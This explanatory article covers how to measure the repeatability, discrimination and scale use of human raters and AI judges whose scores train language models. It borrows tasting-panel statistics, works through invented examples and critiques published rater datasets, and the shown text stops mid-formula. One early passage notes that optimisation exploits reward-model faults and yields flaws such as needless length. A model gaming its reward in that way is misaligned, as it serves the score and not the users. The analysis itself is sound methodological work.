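# Measuring the reliability and scale use of individual human raters and AI judges in training feedback

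## What a rater's score contains

Developers use ratings to help train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A rater scores a model's answer or picks the better of two answers, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer that raters favoured. The rater may be a person or an AI judge, which is another language model running under one fixed prompt and setting.

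Four properties describe how well a single rater scores answers. Repeatability is how closely the rater's scores match when the rater scores the same answer more than once. Discrimination is how well the scores separate better answers from worse ones, relative to the rater's own inconsistency. Agreement is how closely the scores match those of other raters or a reference. Scale use is how the rater turns an impression of quality into a number, including how harsh or generous the scores are and how much of the scale they cover. Sensory scientists developed many of the measurement methods for panels of food tasters, and examination researchers developed others for essay markers.

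### How ratings become training feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on demonstrations, prompts paired with good answers. Demonstrations cost a lot, and qualities like tone or politeness seldom have one correct answer to demonstrate, so in the next stage developers give people the easier task of choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt.

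Those choices train a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that gives a single number for a whole answer. Training assumes the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on d, the reward for answer 1 minus the reward for answer 2, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, while a penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

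Raters matter mainly because of the last step, optimisation. It favours answers with a high predicted reward, including those that the reward model overrates. A fault in the reward model that is barely noticeable on average can therefore cause a regular flaw in the finished model's answers, such as needless length.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on raters' choices. A rater's score can also serve as the reward. Liu and colleagues cite a medical system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o marked answers as correct or incorrect, and training used those marks directly. Developers can do without a rater only where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding.

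Some raters are professionals. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, the journalists Hornstein and Weinberg describe start-ups that contract lawyers, PhD holders and medical doctors to grade models' answers. Other raters are crowd workers, who find tasks through online platforms. Anthropic states in the system card it published with its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 that it engages workers through such platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. AI judges are cheaper. In Constitutional AI, an influential early scheme, a model writes two answers and an AI evaluator picks one.

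Little published work measures how reliable individual raters are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methodology sections had no statistics on agreement between annotators. The training pipeline also tends to lose evidence about individual raters. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when several annotators rank the same output, developers aggregate the rankings, and nobody can tell from an aggregate who was consistent and who was guessing. The standard reward model then treats all the choices as if they came from one shared preference, although annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, as Liu and colleagues point out.

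### The parts of one score

A score of 7 has several causes mixed up in it. One simple way to write them down is this:

**score = rater's offset + rater's spread × item quality + rater's own stable view of the item + noise on the occasion**

An item is whatever the rater rates, usually one answer to one prompt. Its quality is how far it is above or below the average item, so an average answer has quality 0, and one unit of quality is the difference that moves a typical rater by one scale point. The offset is the score this rater tends to give an average answer. The spread is the number of points this rater's score moves for each unit of quality. The own view is whatever this rater sees in this answer, beyond its general quality, every time they rate it. It might come from a dislike of bullet points, or from specialist knowledge that exposes an error. Noise is the part of the score that changes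 from one rating of the same answer to the next, because of tiredness, haste or a slip of the finger.

Suppose an answer has quality +2. One rater has an offset of 6 and a spread of 0.5, particularly likes this answer (+1), and is in a bad mood (−1), so they give it 6 + (0.5 × 2) + 1 − 1 = 7. Another rater has an offset of 5, a spread of 1, no particular view of this answer and no noise, so they give it 5 + (1 × 2) = 7. A single score therefore carries almost no information about the rater who gave it.

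The equation comes from sensory science. In *The Multiplicative Mixed Model with the mumm R package*, Pødenphant, Kristensen and Brockhoff (2018) use a version in which each rater's spread is 1 plus a personal deviation, and they trace the personal scaling term to a 1994 paper by Brockhoff and Skovgaard. They fitted it to data from eight assessors who rated how much of the picture the screen cut off, scoring each of 12 combinations of Bang & Olufsen television set and picture twice. The offsets ranged from 2.9 points below the panel's level to 3.2 above it, and the spreads from 0.39 to 1.85. The two most extreme products differed by 4.5 points for the panel as a whole, which corresponds to about 8.4 points for the assessor with the widest spread and about 1.8 for the one with the narrowest.

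Once the model accounted for how much of the scale each assessor used, differences in the assessors' own views had a standard deviation of only 0.24, against 1.21 for noise, and were not statistically significant. Assessors who seemed to disagree about the televisions were mostly using more or less of the same scale. This finding may not apply as well to ratings of an answer's helpfulness, which leaves far more room for personal views than how much of a picture is missing, something close to a physical fact.

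The four properties correspond to the parts of the score, though not one to one. Repeatability depends on the noise, because every other term in the equation stays the same when the rater scores the same item again. Discrimination depends on the size of the spread relative to the noise. A rater whose scores move two points for a real difference and vary by half a point from noise can show that difference, but a rater whose scores move half a point and vary by two can't. Own views also help discrimination, because even a rater with unusual views separates items clearly if those views are consistent. Own views reduce agreement, and on stricter definitions of agreement so do differences in offset and spread. Scale use consists of the offset, the spread and the cut-offs at which a rater moves from one whole number to the next. A low offset makes a rater severe, and a high one makes a rater lenient.

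Those cut-offs reflect a limit of the equation, which can produce 7.3 or 11 even though a rating form accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 10. The fit is therefore approximate, and worst near the ends of the scale. Researchers who study examinations avoid this problem by modelling the odds of moving from one score to the next. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a model of this kind separately to human and AI raters. The odds of each step up rise with the quality of the item (there, a summary) and fall with the rater's severity, the strictness of the dimension, and a threshold specific to that step. The model has no personal spread term, so it gives two equally severe raters the same odds on the same item and dimension, even if one spreads scores more widely than the other.

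### Tasting panels as instruments

Sensory scientists think of a panel of tasters as a "true measuring instrument", a phrase used in the review *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* (Sipos, Nyitrai and colleagues, 2021). Because the panel is made up of people, its leader has to check each taster. The classic indicators are discrimination, agreement and repeatability, and differences in scale use can distort all three. *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data* makes the statistical case for handling scale use separately. Differences in the range of scores tasters use often account for a good part of what looks like disagreement over products, and an analysis that removes these differences from the error term has more power. *The MAM-CAP table*, a monitoring tool from Peltier and colleagues, added scaling to the three older indicators. It gives each taster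 a colour-coded cell for each sensory attribute that shows all four results, and the four-part check comes from this table.

Two published standards describe how to check an assessor's performance. The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 11132, *Sensory analysis* (2021), gives indicators for the panel and for each member. A panel leader can run a dedicated test, for example with two or three replicates of three or four samples, or monitor data from routine work. The American counterpart, ASTM E3000, *Standard Guide for Measuring and Tracking Performance of Assessors* (2018), covers only individuals. It treats scale use as a diagnostic to examine when one of the other three results is poor. Under either standard, a bad result can lead to retraining or removal from the panel. However, Sipos and colleagues cite a review in which only 20 per cent of the papers used any tool for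 measuring panel performance.

Both documents assume that assessors have been selected and trained, share definitions of the attributes, and all score every product, with the same number of replicates for each sample. ASTM adds that assessors must be motivated, healthy, and willing and able to follow instructions. It expects the panel leader to define each attribute and let assessors experience examples of it, while ISO excludes any method that lacks a single list of attributes common to all assessors. In ASTM's worked example, 12 assessors score 10 apple varieties in three sessions, which makes 360 scores for each attribute. ISO also calls for samples that really differ on the attributes under test. If the products were identical, an assessor would be right to give them identical scores. Ratings of AI answers, especially those from untrained crowd workers, may satisfy few of these conditions.

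Trained tasters and people who rate AI answers are also asked different questions. Tasters report how sour an apple is, which they can do without liking it. Sipos and colleagues remark that decision makers often want to know which product is best, a question that trained assessors cannot answer and that requires a consumer test. People who rate AI answers are asked this consumer question, and judging which answer is "better" usually involves some liking. Anyone who applies ISO 11132 to these raters is therefore using statistics meant for trained tasters.

 

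Repeatability means the same thing for a preference as for a sourness score, so methods borrowed from sensory panels may still be useful. On a sourness panel, a rater's own view is an error that training raters should reduce, but in ratings of AI answers it may be a legitimate preference. Liu and colleagues note that variation in raters' preferences is an object of study in PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries.

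### Four raters and four answers

In this invented example, four raters each score four answers (A, B, C and D) twice on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is best. Each cell shows the first score followed by the second.

| Rater | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 8, 9 |
| Q | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| R | 6, 6 | 7, 6 | 7, 7 | 8, 7 |
| S | 9, 8 | 7, 6 | 5, 4 | 3, 2 |

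P uses nearly the whole scale and ranks the answers clearly, from A at the bottom to D at the top. The second score is always one point higher than the first, but one point is small compared with the difference between the scores for A and D.

Q repeats every score perfectly and has told nobody anything about the answers. Anyone who judged raters on repeatability alone would rank Q first.

R seems to rank the answers in broadly the same order as P, with A lowest and D highest, but scores them all between 6 and 8. A one-point variation, which hardly matters for P, is enough to make neighbouring answers hard to tell apart in R's scores.

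S's scores are as consistent as P's but run in the opposite direction. In the equation, S has a negative spread, and Sipos and colleagues interpret a negative scaling coefficient as a sign that the assessor has misunderstood the scale. S may have taken 1 to mean "best", but the eight scores would look the same if S valued something different in an answer, such as brevity.

### Replicates, designs, gold items and anchor items

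A replicate is a second or later rating of the same item by the same rater under the same conditions. For an AI judge, it is another run with the same prompt and settings. Without replicates, you can't separate noise from the rater's own view, because both show up as a score that the item's quality doesn't explain. Replicates also expose mistakes. In ASTM's apple data, one assessor's three scores for green-apple flavour were 53, 0 and 57 for the variety Braeburn, and 0, 59 and 0 for Top Red. The guide suggests that the two samples may have been swapped in the second session, which would wrongly make the assessor look erratic. Written answers are easier to replicate than apples because the text is identical each time, whereas apples of the same variety differ.

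In a crossed design every rater scores every item, as in the table above. This design is the easiest to analyse, but people can manage it only on a small scale. AI judges can do far more. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a fully crossed grid of judges and essays, with replications, that produced over 100,000 scoring events. Human feedback more often comes from a sparse design, in which each rater scores only a few of the items. *Calibration with confidence* (2015) addresses this case and models each score as the item's true value plus the assessor's bias plus noise, with no term for spread.

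A sparse design works only if the raters' items overlap. Suppose P had scored only A and B, giving 2, 3, 4 and 5, and R had scored only C and D, giving 7, 7, 8 and 7. R's scores are much higher, but it is impossible to tell from these eight scores alone whether R is more lenient or C and D are better answers.

The usual remedy is a fixed set of anchor items that several raters score, or that one rater scores at several times. If R also scores B, giving 7 and 6 where P gave 4 and 5, R is evidently more generous on that answer. However, one anchor is not enough. On A, R is three or four points above P, while on D, R's first score equals P's and the second is two points lower. R would look very lenient if A were the only anchor, and slightly severe if D were. Anchors must cover the range of quality to separate offset from spread. Having the same raters score them month after month also reveals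 drift, which ISO defines for panels as a change in where a constant reference product falls on the scale.

An anchor item doesn't need a known correct score, but a gold item has a rating that the organisers take as known, perhaps because an expert has verified the answer or because someone planted an error in it. Under ISO's definition, an assessor's bias is measured against the true score when that is known and against the panel mean when it is not. Comparing S with the other three raters shows only that S is outvoted, since two lean towards the opposite order and one has no preference. But if a specialist has confirmed that D is correct and that A contains a serious factual error, S has the order wrong.

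## Repeatability: does the rater give the same score again?

The difference between two scores a rater gives the same answer measures the rater's noise, because everything else in the scores cancels out. Repeats in medicine are harder to interpret. Bland (1996), in *Statistics Notes*, explains that two measurements of one patient can differ because the patient varied, the measuring varied, or both. A written answer doesn't change, so a changed score must come from the rater or the conditions in which the rater worked.

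### The within-rater standard deviation

The within-rater standard deviation is the typical distance between a single score and the average score the rater would give the same item over many repeats. To calculate it from two scores per item, we square the gap between each item's scores, average the squares, halve that average and take the square root. We halve the average because each gap contains the noise of two ratings.

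In the example of four raters and four answers, Rater P has a gap of one point on every answer. The average squared gap is 1, half of that is 0.5, and the square root is 0.71. Rater R has gaps of 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the average squared gap is 0.5, half of that is 0.25, and the square root is 0.50.

The repeatability coefficient converts the within-rater standard deviation into a limit that the gap between two replicates should exceed only 5 per cent of the time. The gap has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score, and 95 per cent of normally distributed values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their mean, so the limit is 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 times the within-rater standard deviation. The medical statistics lecture *Measurement in Health and Disease* rounds 1.96 up to 2, which makes the multiplier 2.83.

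| Rater | Gaps, second score minus first | Within-rater standard deviation | Repeatability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0.71 | 1.96 |
| Q | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0, −1, 0, −1 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| S | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0.71 | 1.96 |

A one-point change from P is therefore ordinary, and a two-point change would be a little surprising.

Q gets the best possible result by giving every answer a 7. R also does better than P, partly because R uses less of the scale. If P halved every score, P's standard deviation would also halve, but P would be no more careful.

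The coefficient also assumes that the gaps average zero, but P's are all +1. P seems to have become more generous between the two rounds and otherwise stayed perfectly steady. Calculating the average gap with its sign first helps avoid mistaking a shift like this for random noise.

Another assumption is that noise is the same all along the scale. The lecture shows this failing for cotinine (a trace of tobacco smoke), measured twice in schoolchildren's saliva. The gap between the two measurements grew with the amount of cotinine, and it was exactly zero for children whose level was too low to detect both times, which made the test look more precise than it was. Rating scales have this problem at both ends. A rater who thinks an answer is superb can only give it 10, and will probably give it 10 again.

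Four pairs of scores are also far too few to estimate P's noise precisely. If the noise is normally distributed, an estimate of 0.71 from four pairs is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 2.0. Twenty pairs would narrow the range to about 0.5 to 1.0.

### Immediate, delayed and reworded repeats

Strictly speaking, repeatability requires everything about the measurement to stay constant. *Repeatability of anterior segment measurements by optical coherence tomography*, a study of eye measurements, follows ISO's general definition, in which the constant conditions include the operator, equipment, environment and time between measurements. Researchers who annotate text usually wait before repeating an item, and the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff calls consistency between the two ratings "stability". Repeatability and stability can be quite different for the same rater.

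The main problem with an immediate repeat is that a rater who remembers giving an answer a 7 can write 7 again without rereading it, which makes the rater look more repeatable than they are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend at least 20 other items between the two ratings, which should preferably be in separate sessions. They also recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater.

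Fatigue, learning and changes of mind have little time to act between immediate repeats, so the gaps between repeated scores hardly reflect them, though they may still affect the scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stressful work might shift raters' preferences in one direction. A rater in that state could repeat every score in a session and still be off on all of them. They suggest ways to test this hypothesis and note that most public evidence of strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation.

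After a long delay the rater has probably forgotten the first score, but other things have had more time to change. The rater may be fresh on one occasion and tired on the other, or may expect more of a good answer after seeing a few hundred more. They may also have learned that the answer contains an error, in which case the second score is better than the first but the change still counts as noise. Retesting may also create some of the inconsistency it measures. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Krippendorff's warning that retesting can increase carelessness, distraction and the tendency to relax standards when tired. Checking whether scores rose or fell helps a little to separate these causes, because fatigue and learning will often push many scores the same way, while a change of mind about one answer should not affect the others.

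A reworded repeat tests whether a change of wording that leaves the meaning intact also leaves the score intact. Memory matters less if the rater doesn't recognise the item, and the other three influences depend on the delay, as before. The new difficulty is that someone has to decide that the two versions mean the same thing. If they don't, the rater was right to score them differently. (Swapping the order of two answers is a related test for raters who choose between them.)

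### Retests of human annotators

Few researchers run any of these tests. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Only 56 of them reported whether annotators agreed with themselves over time. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for the paper had measured this self-agreement, although one called it "low-hanging fruit" for checking an annotator. Some researchers repeat a whole task and compare the combined scores, as *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) proposes, but a crowd's average can be steady even when individual raters' scores vary.

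The most reassuring result comes from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). Annotators compared pairs of AI responses in form, in meaning and overall on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Their scores moved by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, depending on the question. Even if no score moved by more than one point, an average of 0.33 means a third of the repeated scores changed, and the within-rater standard deviation is about 0.41. This standard deviation is small for a five-point scale if the raters used most of the scale.

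Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found much less consistency in a more interpretive task. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Shvets measured self-agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low agreement.

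Much of the change in labels followed a pattern. In two of the myths, the expert tended to go through similar labels each time but start them one step earlier or later, and a line-by-line comparison counts every line between the two starting points as a contradiction. The figures don't carry over to scoring a chatbot, because they come from one person doing a quite different task. But the study does show that an expert can be consistent in one part of a task and inconsistent in another, so a single figure for the whole task could mislead.

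Raters can also move closer together when their scores change between two ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, while each annotator's second scores correlated less strongly, and only moderately, with their own first scores. Perhaps both had learned a common standard, but the 250 texts included some on which the annotators had originally been more than 50 points apart, and gaps that large tend to shrink on a second rating because they are partly due to chance.

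### Near-duplicates in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ratings used for AI feedback rarely include deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for accidental ones. PRISM contains people's scores for AI answers on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's scores for how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs of prompts rated by the same person if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 or more points.

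| Dataset | Pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

One PRISM annotator saw the greeting "Hello" with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another such request. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent and that much of what developers treat as preferences may not be preferences.

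I think that conclusion goes further than the data allow, starting with the 15-point limit.

The researchers chose this limit because it is roughly one standard deviation of an annotator's score changes. If those changes are normally distributed around zero, about a third exceed one standard deviation through ordinary noise. The repeatability coefficient would set the limit at about 29 points.

Most of the PRISM pairs aren't repeats either. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had the same prompt, but only 65 had the same answer, and 44 of those also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs the two answers differed, and the rater may have had good reason to prefer one.

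The 44 exact repeats show that people sometimes contradict themselves badly, by 35 points on average. They don't show how often this happens, because the list includes only pairs at least 15 points apart. Calculating a rate would also require the exact repeats with smaller gaps. The greeting alone may account for three of the 44 pairs, since its three scores can be paired in three ways.

The PRISM figures also contain an unexplained discrepancy. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity threshold of 0.9 but has 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9 per cent of them are inconsistent instead of 19.9. The median annotator's 56.4 per cent fits the larger set much better. So does the average gap of 23.7 points for all candidate pairs. If four-fifths of the pairs were less than 15 points apart, the rest would have to be almost 59 points apart on average. Until someone explains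 the difference, neither percentage is a safe estimate of how often PRISM's raters contradict themselves.

The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of these the two prompts differed in how harmful they were. For instance, one prompt asked about gaining the trust of children under 12 and its partner asked about teenagers. In 27 per cent of the 392 comparisons from these four pairs, the rating moved by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected. Raters did what they should have in these roughly 106 comparisons, but the headline figure includes all of them among its 240 inconsistencies.

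The one researcher who classified the prompt pairs judged the remaining three to be proper reworded repeats. For these pairs, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17 per cent. Gaps above 30 points were rare (5 per cent) for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, which averaged 6 out of 100 and so left little room for disagreement. They were more common for the reactor requests (24 per cent) and for two questions about security research (22 per cent). The average scores for the two reactor requests also differed by 15 points, which suggests that many raters saw a difference between them that the researcher didn't.

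### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms prompts. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. If so, averaging over more raters wouldn't remove the bias.

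This analysis sorts prompts into themes such as self-harm, without using any repeats. It measures how much an annotator's scores vary across the different prompts in a theme, then divides that by the variation expected in random sets of the same annotator's scores. A high ratio counts as inconsistency. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a plea for help to a request for instructions. A rater who scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 is telling them apart, but gets a worse ratio than a rater who gives all five 90 and whose scores vary elsewhere. The filter may therefore be removing some of the raters who best distinguish between prompts.

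The ends of the scale could also produce part of the link with harm ratings, though this is an inference from how the ratio works rather than a finding. A severe rater who scores almost every harmful prompt between 90 and 100 has little room to vary within a harmful theme, but their low scores for harmless prompts keep their overall variation high. That rater would have a low ratio and a high average harm rating even if they repeated their scores no more consistently than other raters.

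To count flipped labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and labelled the prompt by whether most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from all of them, changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper doesn't show how 18.6 per cent follows from these counts. It also doesn't compare these results with those from a randomly chosen half, which would probably change some labels too, since some prompts must be close to the 50-point line. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

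### Inattention, no opinion or an opinion formed on the spot

A rater might give the same answer two very different scores for three main reasons. The simplest is inattention, such as skimming the answer or slipping with the mouse. Another is that the rater has no opinion and gives a score only because the form requires one. The political scientist Philip Converse described such "non-attitudes" in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions correlated poorly from one survey to the next. The third reason comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations are on their mind. For example, a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive another. One PRISM annotator scored such a reply 87 and 54.

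Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 exact repeats into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 errors in doing the task and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. They argue that inattention is not a general explanation, because annotators who pass attention checks are still inconsistent and because inconsistency varies with the type of content. The first point is some evidence, though a person can pass a check and still skim the next answer. The second is weaker because the researchers used the type of content to decide what counted as a non-attitude. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes.

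The "Hello" scores could reflect a non-attitude, as the researchers say, but carelessness explains them about as well, because a person with no opinion of a greeting might be expected to give it the same middling score each time. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

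The explanations call for different remedies. Better pay or a slower pace might help with inattention. An "unsure" button would let people without an opinion avoid inventing one, and separate questions about accuracy and tone would make ratings depend less on what the rater happens to be thinking about. But constructed preferences may be worth keeping. Someone who prefers answer A to answer B on three occasions out of four has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. To detect such a preference, the same person must rate the same pair several times, and ordinary feedback data seldom include these repeats.

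## Discrimination: can the rater tell better answers from worse?

Rater Q gave every answer a 7, so Q's scores were perfectly repeatable but did not separate better answers from worse. To detect this problem, we have to compare how much a rater's scores vary between answers with how much they vary when the rater scores the same answer again. Sensory scientists do this with a one-factor analysis of variance on each assessor's scores. Sipos and colleagues define an assessor's discrimination as the ability to show significant differences among products in that analysis.

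### The F ratio for one rater

The analysis produces a number called F, which is the variation between items divided by the variation between replicates.

For Rater P, the variation between replicates is 0.5, the square of the within-rater standard deviation. To find the variation between items, we average P's two scores for each answer, which gives 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5. These averages are 3, 1, 1 and 3 points away from P's overall average of 5.5, and the squares of these distances add up to 20. We multiply by 2, because each average combines two scores, and divide by 3, which is one less than the number of answers. The result is 13.33, so F is 13.33 ÷ 0.5 = 26.7.

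If P couldn't tell the answers apart, the four averages would still differ a little by chance. Both halves of the ratio would then estimate P's noise, and F would typically be near 1. The p-value is the probability that a rater who saw no differences would get an F at least as large as the observed one, assuming normally distributed noise. *Standard Guide for Measuring and Tracking Performance of Assessors* sets the limit on each assessor's p-value at 5 per cent.

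| Rater | Variation between items | Variation between replicates | F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 13.33 | 0.50 | 26.7 | 0.004 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| R | 0.83 | 0.25 | 3.3 | 0.14 |
| S | 13.33 | 0.50 | 26.7 | 0.004 |

R repeats scores more closely than P but discriminates far less. R's variation between replicates is half of P's, but R's variation between items is only a sixteenth of P's. R's averages put the answers in the same order as P's, but with so few scores that could easily be luck. The problem is that R's noise is large for the range that R uses. A narrow range alone wouldn't matter, because F stays the same if a rater halves or doubles every score.

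Q's F is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. A program that skips undefined values would leave Q off the list of weak raters, so it helps to check for constant scores first.

S gets exactly the same F as P while ranking everything backwards, because squaring the distances removes their direction.

This simple version of F also counts P's steady one-point rise between rounds as noise. The ASTM guide avoids this by treating the session as a second factor alongside the sample when calculating an assessor's standard deviation. With that change, P has no noise left, so P's F has no finite value, and R's F rises from 3.3 to 5.0.

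Mistakes in running the test can do more damage. The raw apple scores in *Standard Guide for Measuring and Tracking Performance of Assessors* give Assessor 1 an F of 4.1 for green-apple flavour. The guide suggests that somebody may have swapped two samples in the second session. Reversing the swap raises F to 19.5 and cuts the within-rater standard deviation from 17.5 points to 9.4. The guide's limit in this example is 10 points, so the correction changes the assessor's repeatability result from a fail to a pass. Both F values are clearly significant, so a pass/fail test of discrimination would have missed the problem.

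*Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) uses the same comparison to measure expertise where it is hard to tell whether someone is judging well. It argues that an expert must respond differently to different cases and consistently to similar ones, and combines the two in a ratio called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index. The index separated experts from non-experts in the paper's two studies. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather-related scenarios. In the first of two studies, however, the groups' scores on the index didn't differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience.

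One possible explanation is that a rater can get a high F ratio by applying any consistent rule, even a bad one. A student who always rates dark clouds as dangerous could do as well as a pilot who understands them. A rater who scored chatbot answers purely by length would get a high F ratio on any set of answers with different lengths.

### Plotting each rater's p-value against error

A panel leader with a dozen assessors can see them all at once on a single plot. In the European Sensory Network's *Efficient application of panel monitoring can improve the value* (2008), the sensory scientist Ciarán Forde recommends plotting each assessor's p-value against their mean squared error, which is the variation between replicates. If the p-value is on the vertical axis and error on the horizontal, the corners read as follows:

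- Bottom left (low p-value, low error): the rater separates the items and repeats their scores closely.
- Bottom right (low p-value, high error): the rater's scores move around a lot on the same item, but they move even more between items. Raters who use most of the scale often end up here.
- Top left (high p-value, low error): the rater repeats their scores but hardly separates the items. The ASTM guide describes assessors who stay in a "safe scale range" to hide the fact that they can't detect an attribute.
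- Top right (high p-value, high error): the rater does neither, perhaps because of guessing or confusion about the question.

R is near the top left, while P and S are lower and further to the right. Q would fit the top left corner perfectly but has no p-value to plot. A low error can therefore be a bad sign, and *Flavor Wheel Construction and Sensory Profile Description of Human Milk* advises considering repeatability only alongside the ability to distinguish the samples.

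Compusense, the sensory software company behind *Descriptive Analysis Workbook p vs MSE (Attribute)*, also offers a version of the plot with one graph per panellist and one point per attribute, which shows the attributes that person is struggling with. For AI answers, the attributes could be accuracy, clarity and tone. A rater without legal training might be able to tell which answers about tenancy law are clearer but not which are more accurate.

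Both axes can mislead. Error, like the within-rater standard deviation, shrinks when a rater uses less of the scale. The p-value depends on the amount of data. If R scored each answer ten times instead of twice, with the same noise and the same differences between answers, we would expect an F of about 12.7 instead of 3.3. R would drop to the bottom of the plot without having improved. This matters especially for AI judges, because they can easily produce thousands of replicates, which gives even a very weak judge a tiny p-value.

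### The reliability ratio

The reliability ratio avoids this dependence on the number of replicates:

**reliability ratio = item variance ÷ (item variance + noise variance)**

The item variance is how much the rater's scores would vary from item to item without noise. We estimate it by subtracting the variation between replicates from the variation between items, then dividing the difference by the number of replicates. For P this is (13.33 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 6.42, so the ratio is 6.42 ÷ (6.42 + 0.5) = 0.93. S also gets 0.93. R's item variance is 0.29, which gives a ratio of 0.54. A ratio of 1 would mean no noise, and 0 would mean only noise.

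The reliability of 0.93 describes P and these four answers together, not P alone. The noise variance comes from P, but the item variance depends both on P's own views and how widely P spreads the scores, and on how much the answers really differ.

Suppose P now scores four decent answers that differ only a quarter as much as A, B, C and D, so P's average scores also differ a quarter as much. Variances use squared distances, so the item variance falls to a sixteenth, from 6.42 to 0.40. P is as careful as before, so the noise variance is still 0.5. The ratio is now 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.45.

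Comparing this figure with R's 0.54 from the original answers would make R look like the better rater, but R's ratio would fall to about 0.07 if R scored the new answers. Comparisons between raters are therefore safe only when they score the same items. Conversely, adding a few pages of gibberish to the set would improve almost every rater's ratio.

Tasting panels have the same problem. *Effect of xylo‐oligosaccharides (XOS) addition on technological and sensory attributes of cookies* reports that assessors discriminated less well on salt, baking soda, off-taste and after-taste, and attributes this to the cookies being very similar in these respects. The human milk study found relatively low F values for aroma and suggests that the milk's faint smell was responsible. These explanations are plausible, but a low F alone doesn't show whether the products were similar or the panel missed the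 differences.

The ratio's dependence on the items can be useful. If a rater's job is to score answers that are all fairly good, a ratio of 0.45 on such answers is a warning that single scores mean little. The test items should then resemble the real ones, and anyone who reports the ratio should also report how varied the items were. A figure that carries over to other items requires a different measure, such as the discrimination parameter in latent-trait models, which estimate raters and items jointly.

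### An AI judge and an error-free scorer with the same coefficient

Some reliability statistics need only one run of an AI judge, which makes them attractive but easy to misread. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026, preprint) examines one of them, the Kuder-Richardson statistic KR-20, which applies to checklists where each point gets a yes or a no.

KR-20 treats the points on the checklist as if they were repeated measurements of the same answer. It is high when answers that satisfy one point tend to satisfy the others as well. For a checklist of K points, the formula is:

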